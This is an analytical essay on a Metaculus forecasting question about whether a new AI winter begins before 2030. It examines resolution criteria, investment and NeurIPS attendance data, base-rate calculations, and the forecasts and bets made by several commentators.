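# The Metaculus question on whether a new AI winter begins before 2030

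## What the question asks and how it would be resolved

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply. Writers on the field usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one from about 1987 to 1993. The question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored on their accuracy, is whether another will begin before 2030.

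Searches did not find the question's page, so its author, opening date, wording, thresholds, data sources, forecast history and any later clarifications are unconfirmed. But the rules that apply to every Metaculus question are public, and people have tried several times to define "AI winter" in measurable terms. These rules and definitions are enough to work out which details of the criteria would decide the answer.

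### The two earlier winters

The first AI winter followed some very large promises, a few of which Erich Grunewald (2023) collects in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that AI systems would be able to do any work a human can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". The New York Times reported that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, was the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Other AI researchers found this sort of talk infuriating. Researchers delivered far less than was promised. Grunewald reckons that even adequate machine translation did not arrive until the mid-2010s.

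Governments made the cuts because most of the money was public. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a harsh assessment of the field, and British funders then withdrew support from AI research at most universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut back around the same time. Grunewald treats the Lighthill report as the trigger and the failure to meet grandiose goals as the underlying cause.

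The second boom was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to narrow problems, and on a revival of neural networks. Companies bought expert systems, and some bought Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI software. The expert systems were brittle and did not scale up. The neural networks learned slowly, made many errors and performed badly on cases unlike their training examples. Limited computing power was part of the problem. Grunewald estimates that a dollar spent on a Lisp machine bought roughly one to ten million times less computation than a dollar spent on hardware in 2023. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending again soon afterwards.

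The first AI winter showed up mainly in government research grants, while the second also showed up in sales of commercial products. AI money now comes mostly from companies and private investors, so private investment is a suitable measure for a forecasting question today. But it would have missed most of the first winter, when there was little private investment in AI.

Grunewald thinks the lack of impressive results mattered most in both cases. He argues that if AI had worked well, people would have kept investing through a recession and a shortage of academic funding. That seems plausible, but a rule based only on the size of a fall in funding doesn't take its cause into account. He also lists restrictive legislation, spectacular accidents, great-power conflict and extreme economic downturns as possible routes to a winter. If a war halved AI investment in 2028, a question with only a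 funding threshold would resolve the same way as if disappointment with the technology had caused the fall.

### How a Metaculus question works

Anyone with an account can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The most important part they edit is the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares these criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters agree to a scoring method when they take part, and two careful readers should have the same idea of what would count.

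The resolution criteria override the question's background section if the two conflict. The question could therefore resolve as No despite a slump that newspapers called an AI winter, if the slump missed a threshold, or as Yes after a slump that nobody called a winter. Metaculus had a similar problem with a question on whether Russia would order a general mobilization by January 2023. The criteria defined the phrase differently from its ordinary meaning and did not adequately cover the partial mobilization that Russia did order.

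On a yes/no question, each forecaster enters a probability. The site then shows a community prediction, which is the median of these forecasts with more weight given to recent ones. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest forecast up, reaches half of the overall total. If three people have answered 2%, 5% and 20%, the ordinary median is 5%. But if the person at 20% forecast yesterday and has a weight of 3, while the other two forecast long ago and have a weight of 1 each, the weighted median is 20%. These weights are invented, and no single person has this much influence when there are many forecasters. On a question with little activity, though, a few people who updated last month can change the community prediction substantially.

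Metaculus differs from a betting market in that forecasters don't stake money, and from an opinion poll in that they report what they expect rather than what they want. The argument for trusting the median is that individual errors tend to cancel out, but Metaculus notes that this happens only if the whole group isn't biased in the same direction.

Each Metaculus question has an open date, when forecasting begins, a close date, when it stops, and a resolution date, when the answer should be known. The resolution date is often just a guess. On Metaculus, "before 2030" means before 00:00 Coordinated Universal Time on 1 January 2030, unless the question's author specified another time zone.

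Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Besides resolving it yes or no, they can declare it Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question fails to cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Administrators may also clarify the criteria of an open question, though they are reluctant to do so once people have forecast, because changing the meaning can hurt forecasters who read the old text correctly. They normally record such changes in the question's text and in the comments, so a reader needs to check both.

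### The 2018 "AI winter index"

Metaculus has hosted a question about an AI winter before. Anthony (2018), almost certainly Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, opened it on 18 June 2018 and asked what value an "AI winter index" would have at the end of 2021. The question was numeric, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of values instead of estimating the chance of a yes. Seventy-nine people took part, and forecasting closed on 1 January 2021. The final community value was -0.632, and the question resolved at -0.5 on 2 February 2022.

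The index's negative value is hard to interpret because it depends on a formula in the question's text, and no copy of that formula was found. The value might mean that AI activity had shrunk. It might equally mean that the signs of a winter were absent, if the question's author built the index so that higher numbers meant stronger signs of a winter. Zero may not be the neutral point either. The gap of 0.132 between forecast and result is also hard to judge. It would be a fairly small error on a scale from -1 to 1, but a large one if most plausible outcomes lay within 0.1 of each other. Without the formula, the index is no evidence of whether forecasters in 2018 expected a winter.

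Anthony's question closed a year before the day whose value it concerned, after 928 of the 1,292 days between its opening and the end of 2021. Early closing was normal then. Because of how scoring worked at the time, Metaculus advised authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way to its resolution, advice it has since dropped. Forecasters therefore couldn't revise the -0.632 forecast in response to events in 2021. An AI winter question of similar age with a 2030 deadline might also stop taking forecasts well before the end, which would leave an outdated probability on its page, so it is worth checking the close date before quoting that probability.

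### A simpler yardstick, and its trouble

A forecasting question can also represent a vague idea with a single, easily checked number instead of an index, in the hope that the number reflects the rest. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been suggesting that the AI boom of the time was not very different from earlier ones, proposed such a question at a Foresight Institute conference. *Another AI Winter*, a LessWrong forum post from around the end of 2019, opens with his proposal, which asked whether the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would fall by 20% over the next year. The proposal got its own Metaculus page. Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered a topic for forecasting, not a prediction. He chose it because people could verify it within a year and because it bore on the chances of other things he had talked about.

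Commenters quickly found a weakness in the headcount threshold. One calculated that 20% meant about 170 people. Another pointed out that Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led DeepMind's applied work, was leaving for Google, so the laboratory might lose applied staff and cross the threshold while its research continued as before. The commenter thought this would be little evidence of a winter. A third disagreed, arguing that companies do exactly this in a winter: they stop trying to apply the fashionable method and go back to looking for new ones. Both readings are reasonable, and headcount can't settle which is right. On whether AI overall would decline over the next five years or so, *Another AI Winter* gives a 50% chance that the answer will be ambiguous.

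That figure is high for such a simple-sounding question because AI consists of many industries, some of which can slump while others grow.

### The clauses that would decide the answer

Grunewald offers the plainest definition: an AI winter is a drawdown of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. A drawdown is the percentage fall of a figure from an earlier peak. If I(t) is investment in year t, and M(t) is the highest annual figure up to and including that year, then

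D(t) = 1 − I(t) / M(t)

and the winter arrives in the first year in which D(t) reaches 0.5.

Whether a fall in investment counts as a winter can depend on the baseline. If investment ran 100, 200, 140 and 98 over four years, the last year would be 51% below the peak, which is a winter under Grunewald's rule. It would be 30% below the year before, which is not a winter under a rule that requires investment to halve within a year. It would be only 2% below the first year, which might be when the question was written. In a field that has grown fast, a fixed early baseline makes a yes very hard to reach, because investment would first have to lose all the growth since then.

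Grunewald's rule, in that form, has no minimum length, so one terrible year would be enough, although a winter in the ordinary sense lasts several. If the invented series recovered to 190 in its fifth year, most people would call the episode a crash, not a winter. A rule that required two consecutive years below half of the peak would not count it as a winter either.

The resolution also depends on how many indicators must fall. Grunewald holds that a winter requires a fall in funding as well as in interest or excitement. Expectations for self-driving cars went unmet and public interest clearly declined, but he does not count this as a winter for the field because its companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade. A question that accepted a fall in either interest or funding might have counted it. Suppose funding has a 10% chance of crossing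 its threshold and interest a 20% chance. The chance that both cross is then at most 10%, while the chance that at least one does is between 20% and 30%. Two people who agree completely about the future of AI could therefore give answers several times apart if one of them misread whether both falls were required.

The word "begin" also makes the question harder to resolve, because a decline could start in late 2029 and nobody would know by the deadline whether it would last. The criteria might let administrators wait for later data and backdate the winter to its start, or they might require the whole decline to happen before 2030. If they required two consecutive low years before 2030, the first could be no later than 2028.

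The last issue is the source of the figures. Metaculus had to leave a question about the price of ransomware kits unresolved because Microsoft's annual report, the intended source, no longer included the number. Administrators may use an equivalent source by default, but they could not find one. A question about Substack's score on Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, went wrong because the score depends on the date range the user selects, and the author had not specified one. An AI winter question that relied on search data would have to fix that range in advance, and one that relied on a yearly investment report would need to specify what happens if the publisher changes what it counts as AI.

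## Checking investment and attendance figures for a collapse

One way to test for a winter is to measure how far yearly investment or attendance figures have fallen from their peak and compare the drop with a threshold, such as Grunewald's 50%. This is simple to calculate, but the figures can fall steeply for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects, and they can hold steady while much of the field runs short of money.

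### Attendance at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is the largest of the main AI research conferences, so its attendance is a natural measure of researchers' interest. Its 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists attendance back to 2010, when 1,354 people attended.

| Year | Place | Attendance | Fall from earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | none |
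| 2020 | Online | 22,823 | none |
| 2021 | Online | 17,091 | 25% |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | 33% |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 | 28% |
| 2024 | Vancouver and online | 19,756 | 13% |
| 2025 | San Diego, Mexico City and online | about 26,382 | none |

Conference attendance rose every time if a resolver ignores the two online-only years. It jumped 76% in 2020, when the pandemic moved the conference online and nobody had to pay for a flight or a hotel. Attendance then fell by a third by 2022 and stayed below the 2020 peak for four years, which could be mistaken for a long slump. The 2022 meeting in New Orleans was still 18% larger than the last one before the pandemic.

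The parts of the 2025 figure don't add up to its stated total. The fact sheet lists about 24,500 people in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online, which makes 27,329, or 947 more than the stated 26,382. Rounding and duplicate registrations might account for some of the gap, but the fact sheet doesn't explain it. It also counts registrants for 2025 but "attendance" for earlier years, and some people who register don't go. Half of the stated total is 13,191, while half of the sum of the parts is 13,665. A later count of 13,400 would therefore be a collapse measured against the sum, but a near miss measured against the stated total.

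On either reading, a 50% fall would only return NeurIPS to about its size in 2019, when it was already nearly ten times as large as in 2010. *Another AI Winter*, written around the end of 2019, said conference attendance already looked like a boom and bust. It speculated that many attendees would find they had no aptitude for more than routine AI work and would get little out of coming back, but the next in-person meeting was larger.

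The 2026 figure will be hard to compare with any of these. NeurIPS (2026) split the conference between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris and allocated registrations to each site. Searches up to early December 2026 found no attendance total. A fall from 2025 could just mean that the three venues had less room, and the 2026 registration form marked two sessions as sold out. The number of papers submitted, 21,575 in 2025, doesn't depend on venue size and would probably be a better guide to researchers' interest.

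Total attendance across many conferences is less sensitive to one organiser's choices. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 101,120 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025, about a quarter of them at NeurIPS. But the pandemic moved many of these conferences online at once, which distorts the total too. Attendance at ICML, another large machine learning conference, spiked in 2021, which Stanford HAI attributes to its virtual format. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, also notes that online and hybrid formats can raise participation and make years harder to compare.

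The attendance total also depends on which conferences are counted. The text of the Stanford report names 16, but the individual figures add up to the published total only if a seventeenth is included, the language-processing conference ACL, which had 6,330 attendees. ICCV, a computer vision conference with 7,730 attendees in 2025, meets only in odd-numbered years, so the total could drop by almost 8% in 2026 without any loss of interest.

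### Corporate investment

The AI Index also has a long public series on investment, and this one came close to a 50% fall. According to the economics chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), global corporate investment in AI was $360.73 billion in 2021, $253.25 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. The drawdown in 2023 was

D = 1 − 201 / 360.73 = 0.443

or 44%. Investment recovered to $253.02 billion in 2024 and then more than doubled, to $581.69 billion, in 2025.

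ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the lowest year in this slump, 2023, was the first full year of the boom in large language models. Gizmodo (2024) noted how odd it was that investment had fallen for a second year during what most people considered peak AI hype. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found that private investment in AI as a whole declined in 2023, while funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion.

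The series that fell is a total of four kinds of transaction, compiled by Quid, which supplies the data: mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, private investment such as venture capital rounds, and public offerings of shares. Between 2021 and 2023 mergers and acquisitions fell 53%, from $175.36 billion to $82.26 billion, but private investment fell only 28%, from $145.4 billion to $104.34 billion. The fall in mergers and acquisitions would have counted as a winter if the question had tracked them alone, but the fall in private investment was far too small to count as one.

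Quid also defines AI companies broadly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.54 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars, as the largest private investment of 2022. The second-largest acquisition it lists is the $17.18 billion purchase of Citrix, a business software company. A slump in such deals would be weak evidence that investors had lost faith in AI research.

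### Revised figures

Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which raises the totals for past years. The 2021 figure has more than doubled since Stanford HAI first published it in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022).

| Year | As first published | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $176.47 billion | $360.73 billion |
| 2022 | $189.59 billion | $253.25 billion |
| 2023 | $189.2 billion | $201 billion |
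| Change, 2021 to 2023 | up 7% | down 44% |

A resolver who recorded each year's figure when it was first published would have seen no fall. The fall appears only if all the figures come from the same edition, so the criteria would need to require this. They would also need to specify which edition, because revised figures in a later one could move the fall across the threshold after the question had resolved.

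Deals can also move between years. The 2022 edition lists Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech recognition company, under 2021, but the 2023 edition lists it under 2022, probably because Microsoft announced the deal in 2021 and completed it in 2022. The $8 billion purchase of Avast, a security software company, moved in the same way. If a deal as large as Nuance had moved out of 2023, that year's drawdown would have been 49.8%.

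Company counts have the same weakness. The 2022 edition showed the number of newly funded AI companies falling from 1,051 in 2019 to 746 in 2021, which might have looked like an early sign of trouble, but the next year's edition put the 2021 figure at 1,669.

### Data centres and chips

The investment series leaves out the data centres that large companies build with their own money. Google's $40 billion commitment to data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas doesn't change Quid's total, because Google isn't buying a stake in an AI company. Stanford HAI reports this capital spending separately. A question that used only the corporate investment series could therefore fail to count a collapse in construction, or resolve Yes while construction was still growing.

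Chip sales cover much of this gap, because data centres need chips whoever pays for them. Nvidia, the main supplier, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93% came from data centres, and there is no drawdown. Nvidia is only one company, though, and its revenue could fall because customers switched to a competitor's chips or started designing their own.

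The research group Epoch AI measures computing power instead of money. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), it estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Sales are still rising, so this slowdown isn't a drawdown. *Another AI Winter* called the trend in computing power a much more important measure than attendance. That seems right for judging technical progress, but the trend is weaker evidence about funding because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computation fell by 80% in a year, buyers could spend half as much and still get 2.5 times the computing power.

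A halving would also erase fewer years of growth now than it would have in a slow-growing field. Half of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue is about $58 billion, roughly what the company took in a year earlier. Half of the 2025 investment total is $291 billion, more than companies invested in 2024.

Such a fall could still do serious damage, because companies have made plans that assume further growth. OpenAI, for example, signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing capacity starting in 2027, which averages $60 billion a year. A return to 2024 funding levels would make commitments like that much harder to meet.

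### A bet on an AI crash

Two people ran into many of these problems when they negotiated a public bet on whether the AI market would crash. The sceptic expected a crash by 2029, arguing that AI companies were spending too much on data centres to run products that cheaper or free models could often replace. Investment was the obvious thing to bet on, but they struggled to find a measure of it that both would accept.

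They considered AI's share of venture capital deals, but the sceptic's opponent worried that one huge round for a company such as SpaceX or Stripe could dominate the total. They also considered the size of the next funding round at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a healthy company that only wanted some extra cash could have triggered that condition by raising a small round.

Another idea was to set a threshold for Anthropic's valuation, such as $30 billion. The sceptic feared that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price until they had no choice, so the valuation would stay high well into a crash. The threshold would also have become outdated by September 2025, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, according to the timeline in the 2026 AI Index. The company would then have had to lose 84% of its value to reach $30 billion.

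The two also disagreed about Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains new startups. The opponent thought the proportion of its startups working on AI would fall early in a crash, because its staff follow the market closely and can change course fast. The sceptic thought Y Combinator was at the centre of the hype and would be among the last to give up on AI.

The sceptic and the opponent compromised on revenue as the measure for their bet, partly because the opponent wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider stock market. One reader pointed out that the terms seemed to require AI companies' revenue to drop by at least half. But the sceptic thought that in the most likely crash, investment would collapse while subscription revenue mostly held up, in which case the sceptic would lose the bet despite being right about the crash. The sceptic conceded that revenue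 was an indirect measure, but accepted the terms in return for high odds.

Revenue has the advantage that customers, not investors, determine it. But private companies don't have to publish their accounts, and the AI Index compiles its revenue estimates from company statements and press reports and treats them as a guide only to whether revenue is rising or falling.

### False alarms and missed winters

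Requiring two indicators to fall together for two years would not have prevented a false alarm in the recent past. Suppose the rule had been that NeurIPS attendance and corporate investment must both be at least 25% below their peaks for two years running. In 2022, attendance was 33% below its peak and investment was 30% below. In 2023, attendance was 28% below and investment was 44% below. Under this rule, an AI winter would have started in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

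A 50% threshold would have avoided that mistake, and so would a better measure of interest, such as the share of American job advertisements that ask for AI skills. According to Stanford HAI, that share rose from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.9% in 2022, while investment dropped by about a third.

Spending can also halve while the technology keeps developing. The dot-com crash would probably meet Grunewald's definition if it were applied to the internet, but few people would call the following years an internet winter, because internet use kept growing. In the comments on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald concedes that the definition may be too inclusive. He can imagine investment falling by half and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, still arriving within five years. The definition still works as a test of funding, but it is a poor test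 of whether AI has stopped improving.

The figures could also miss a real winter, most likely when a few companies receive most of the money. Generative AI companies took $170.9 billion of the $344.7 billion of private investment in 2025, and OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one round. If funding for generative AI then grew by half while funding for every other kind of AI fell by 80%, the total would fall by only 16%, but people working in robotics or medical AI might reasonably say that a winter had begun in their fields. Mergers can also hide trouble, because the price counts as investment even when a stronger company buys a failing one.

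Quid's private investment figures also leave out government funding, and cuts to it caused the first AI winter. The AI Index cites an estimate that Chinese state-backed funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A government could withdraw support on that scale without directly affecting Quid's figures.

The 2026 edition of the AI Index appeared in April and covered investment up to 2025. On the same schedule, someone resolving the question on 1 January 2030 would have to wait until about April for the first estimate of investment in 2029.

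## Estimating the probability, and how forecasts moved from 2018 to 2026

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to set aside everything known about today's AI companies and count how often winters have begun. Two have started in the roughly 70 years since 1956, when the field's founding workshop took place at Dartmouth College. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that a winter begins in a given year if one hasn't begun already, is therefore

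h = 2 / 70 ≈ 2.9% a year

If the hazard is the same every year, the chance that a winter begins within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

This comes to about 25% for a full decade. Only 3.07 years remain between early December 2026 and the end of 2029, so the chance is now about 8.5%.

A forecast on this question should therefore fall over time even if nothing happens. The base rate alone would have given 25% in January 2020 and 18% in January 2023, and would give 3% in January 2029 if no winter had begun by then.

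Two past winters are a weak basis for an estimate. Even if winters begin at random with a constant hazard rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.35% to 10% a year, which puts the chance for the remaining time between 1% and 27%. A new winter can't begin during an old one, and leaving out the dozen or so winter years raises the 8.5% estimate to about 10%. The constant hazard rate is a more doubtful assumption than the choice of years, because both winters followed booms and a boom is under way now.

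Past falls in investment are another possible base rate. A footnote in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* lists a 49% fall in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, a 48% fall in private investment in crypto companies from 2018 to 2019, and a 24% fall in solar energy investment from 2011 to 2013. With the 44% fall that ended in 2023, AI investment has dropped by more than 40% twice in eleven years, but never by 50%. Two falls in eleven years would imply a 45% chance of another within three years. A question with a 40% threshold would therefore have a high base rate, but there would be no past cases in this period for a 50% threshold. Later revisions to the 2014 or 2015 figures could also have pushed the 49% fall past 50%.

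### Separating news from the passing of time

It is unknown how the community prediction moved after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or during the bubble fears of late 2025. Other forecasts can't show how it moved, because their definitions and deadlines were different.

Anyone who does have the graph can separate news from the passing of time by turning each probability back into a yearly hazard:

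h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Suppose the community prediction was 20% in January 2023, with seven years left. That implies a hazard, or yearly chance of a winter beginning, of about 3.1%. If the prediction is now 9%, the hazard is still about 3%, so forecasters have hardly changed their minds even though the prediction has more than halved. If the prediction is still 20%, the hazard has risen to 7%, so forecasters have become more worried even though the prediction hasn't changed.

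The formula spreads the risk evenly over the remaining time, which might not fit the question's criteria. If they required two consecutive years of low investment before 2030, the probability should drop almost to zero once it was clear that investment in 2028 had not been low.

### Forecasts by individuals

In *Another AI Winter* (December 2019), Peter McCluskey gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the result would be ambiguous. He thought that companies get faster and somewhat wiser feedback than universities, so future busts would be shorter and activity would stay closer to its long-term trend. Venture funding for AI had levelled off without the excitement he would expect from a bubble. The growth in computing power for AI research looked unsustainable to him, but he was willing to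 bet that researchers would spend more on computing power in 2024 than in 2019, a bet he would surely have won.

McCluskey's 10% would not necessarily translate into 10% on Metaculus. Nobody receives a score when a question resolves as Ambiguous, so a forecaster should consider only the cases that end in yes or no. With 10% for yes and 40% for no, the forecast would be 20%. But precise criteria would give a definite answer in many of McCluskey's ambiguous cases, such as the investment slump of 2022 and 2023, and the right forecast would depend on whether those cases resolved as yes or no.

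Grunewald's forecast was a reply to William Eden, who had argued in a Twitter thread that another winter was coming. As *The Prospect of an AI Winter* summarises the thread, Eden thought AI systems were too unreliable for the most valuable work, where being right 99% of the time isn't enough. He expected the world's computing power to grow at most another 100-fold, which he thought too little for transformative AI. He also doubted that AI would be profitable, since a ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search.

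Grunewald estimated a 5% chance that annual investment would halve by 2030. He argued that AI looks unreliable because people pay attention to the hardest things it can do, while its performance on any particular task usually improves quickly. He expected falling hardware costs to close the gap with search within three to six years, and thought ChatGPT and similar products would be profitable within one or two years if they weren't already.

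Demand turned out to be even stronger than Grunewald had reason to expect. OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024 and took in $3.7 billion, though it also lost about $5 billion that year. Eden's limit on computing power looks too low. Epoch AI's estimated growth rates imply that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixtyfold between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, and it is still rising. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because Eden was talking about all the computing power in the world.

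Grunewald also thought there was a more than 30% chance that companies building products on other firms' models were overhyped, and named Character.AI, a chatbot company valued at $1 billion, as an example. He didn't expect such failures to cause a winter, because he thought these companies would fail when more general AI systems made them obsolete. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, and no general collapse followed. This only partly supports his reasoning, because lawsuits over the deaths of young users had also hurt the company.

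Readers disagreed with the 5% in both directions. One commenter put the chance of investment halving above 30%, and another thought even that was much too low because investment so often booms and busts. Grunewald replied that he had chosen a permissive definition to be generous to Eden, and that most of the pushback elsewhere had come from people who thought he was taking the possibility of a winter too seriously.

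Remmelt Ellen, the sceptic in the bet on an AI crash, was far more confident of trouble. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), Ellen predicted a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI company shares, both lasting at least three months, by August 2029. Ellen then revised the forecast six times in seven months.

| Date | Chance | What Ellen cited |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | over 80% | Spending of more than $600 billion a year for little revenue |
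| 10 October 2024 | over 90% | No new reason |
| 11 November 2024 | 80% | Return to the first estimate |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Tech leaders' influence on the new US government |
| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft cancelling data centre deals, cheap competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | Overreaction in February, OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-5, a possible recession |
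| 17 March 2025 | 70% | Two hours spent listing and weighing the factors |

The forecast fell 40 points between November and February. About two of those points were due to the passing of time, and the rest to Ellen changing his view of the same few years. In March he concluded that he had overreacted, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single figure in the series.

In May 2025 Ellen bet on a version of this view against Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was a crash by the end of 2026, and Ellen would pay $5,000 if there wasn't. A crash meant that at least two of these happened: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, or Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5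 billion in any quarter.

At these odds, the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.7%. Ellen thought the probability was about a quarter, which gave him an expected profit of $2,500. Abramovitch thought it was about 4%, mostly from fraud or turmoil at one of the companies, which gave him an expected profit of $3,800. Ellen later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose money. By early 2026, a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* had worked out that Ellen could no longer win, since OpenAI alone had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025. Abramovitch had also asked for payment by then.

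These forecasts are easier to compare as yearly chances, although they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey, December 2019 | Clear decline of AI overall | About the end of 2024 | 10% | 2% |
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Annual investment halves | End of 2029 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Commenter on Grunewald, March 2023 | Annual investment halves | End of 2029 | over 30% | over 5% |
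| Ellen, March 2025 | Investment and shares fall sharply for three months | August 2029 | 70% | 24% |
| Ellen, May 2025 | AI companies' revenue collapses | End of 2026 | 25% | 16% |
| Abramovitch, May 2025 | AI companies' revenue collapses | End of 2026 | 4% | 2% |

With no news, Grunewald's 5% would have fallen to about 2% by now, and Ellen's 70% to about 52%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a three-month slump is a much easier condition to meet than a halving of a whole year's investment. But most of it comes from disagreement about whether the spending can pay for itself.

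### Routes to a winter before 2030

Grunewald thought a winter would most likely happen because AI stopped getting more useful, perhaps because larger models brought no further gains or companies ran out of good training data. This was a common worry in 2024. In August of that year, Igor Krawczuk, an AI researcher whom Ellen quotes, said he would be surprised if investment lasted unless the leading labs made plausible progress on reasoning and planning within months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September, and corporate investment more than doubled in 2025.

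A more likely route to an AI winter now is that AI works but earns too little to cover what companies are spending on it. If spending on chips keeps growing at its recent pace, AI software would need to bring in something like a trillion dollars a year by 2030. That could happen. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the top two labs alone would exceed that rate in 2030, though only nine people had answered the question. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% and the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Growth of 47% a quarter is still very fast, but spending plans this large leave little room for a year of ordinary growth.

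Debt makes a shortfall more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at the insurer Allianz, warned of a bubble in June 2026 and pointed out that shareholders will put up with distant promises while bondholders want their interest payments. JPMorgan's analysts raised their target for the American stock market the same week but warned of a possible flash crash. A fall in share prices wouldn't by itself resolve a question about investment. Nvidia's shares rose sixteenfold in the three years to October 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?*, so they could have halved and still been worth eight times as much as in 2022.

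Spending could also level off. One commenter on *The Prospect of an AI Winter* noted that the cost of the largest training runs had been rising about tenfold every two years, and at that rate a single run would cost $100 billion by 2032. Another expected an "AI autumn", with steady investment, wide use and slower progress. If spending levelled off like this, the question would resolve as No.

A few huge deals could cause the opposite problem. Subran also mentioned someone who had just received $70 billion "to get us to space", apparently Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI. If the AI Index counts share sales like this as AI investment, the total could reach a peak in 2026 that would be hard to match in later years, and part of a later fall would happen only because the largest companies had already sold their shares.

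A general recession could add to any of this. Ellen argued that most people treat AI subscriptions as a luxury and would cancel them in a downturn, because free alternatives are nearly as good. That seems more plausible for chatbots than for coding tools that companies now use every day.

A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be a severe supply shock, but its effect on investment is hard to predict. Grunewald suggested that the United States and China might destroy each other's chip factories, making AI companies a worse investment, but added that rebuilding could raise investment. Another commenter expected a war to increase AI spending because governments usually spend more on research in wartime. Scarcity would push up chip prices, so companies could spend as much as before and get far less computing power.

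Governments or labs could also slow AI down on purpose. Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, has had markets on this. One with a 2030 deadline, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, stood at 18% in October 2025. Despite its title, it resolves as Yes only if polls in three countries find that most people see AI as a threat to humanity and humans then deliberately slow its development. The traders' probability for a deliberate slowdown alone should therefore have been at least 18%. But the market's creator decides partly by judgement whether development has slowed significantly, and the rules don't require funding to fall. A similar market, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, accepts a slowdown over any 12-month period before the end of 2030.

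Support for slowing down has grown since then, including among the people running the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting governments block risky training and having labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The same month, President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

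If the criteria measured only funding, a deliberate slowdown would count if spending fell far enough. But a three-month wait would be unlikely to halve a year's investment, and even under a long ban on training stronger models, companies could still spend on running the ones they have. If the criteria also required interest in AI to fall, a deliberate slowdown would probably not count, because governments are most likely to impose one when the public is paying more attention to AI than ever.

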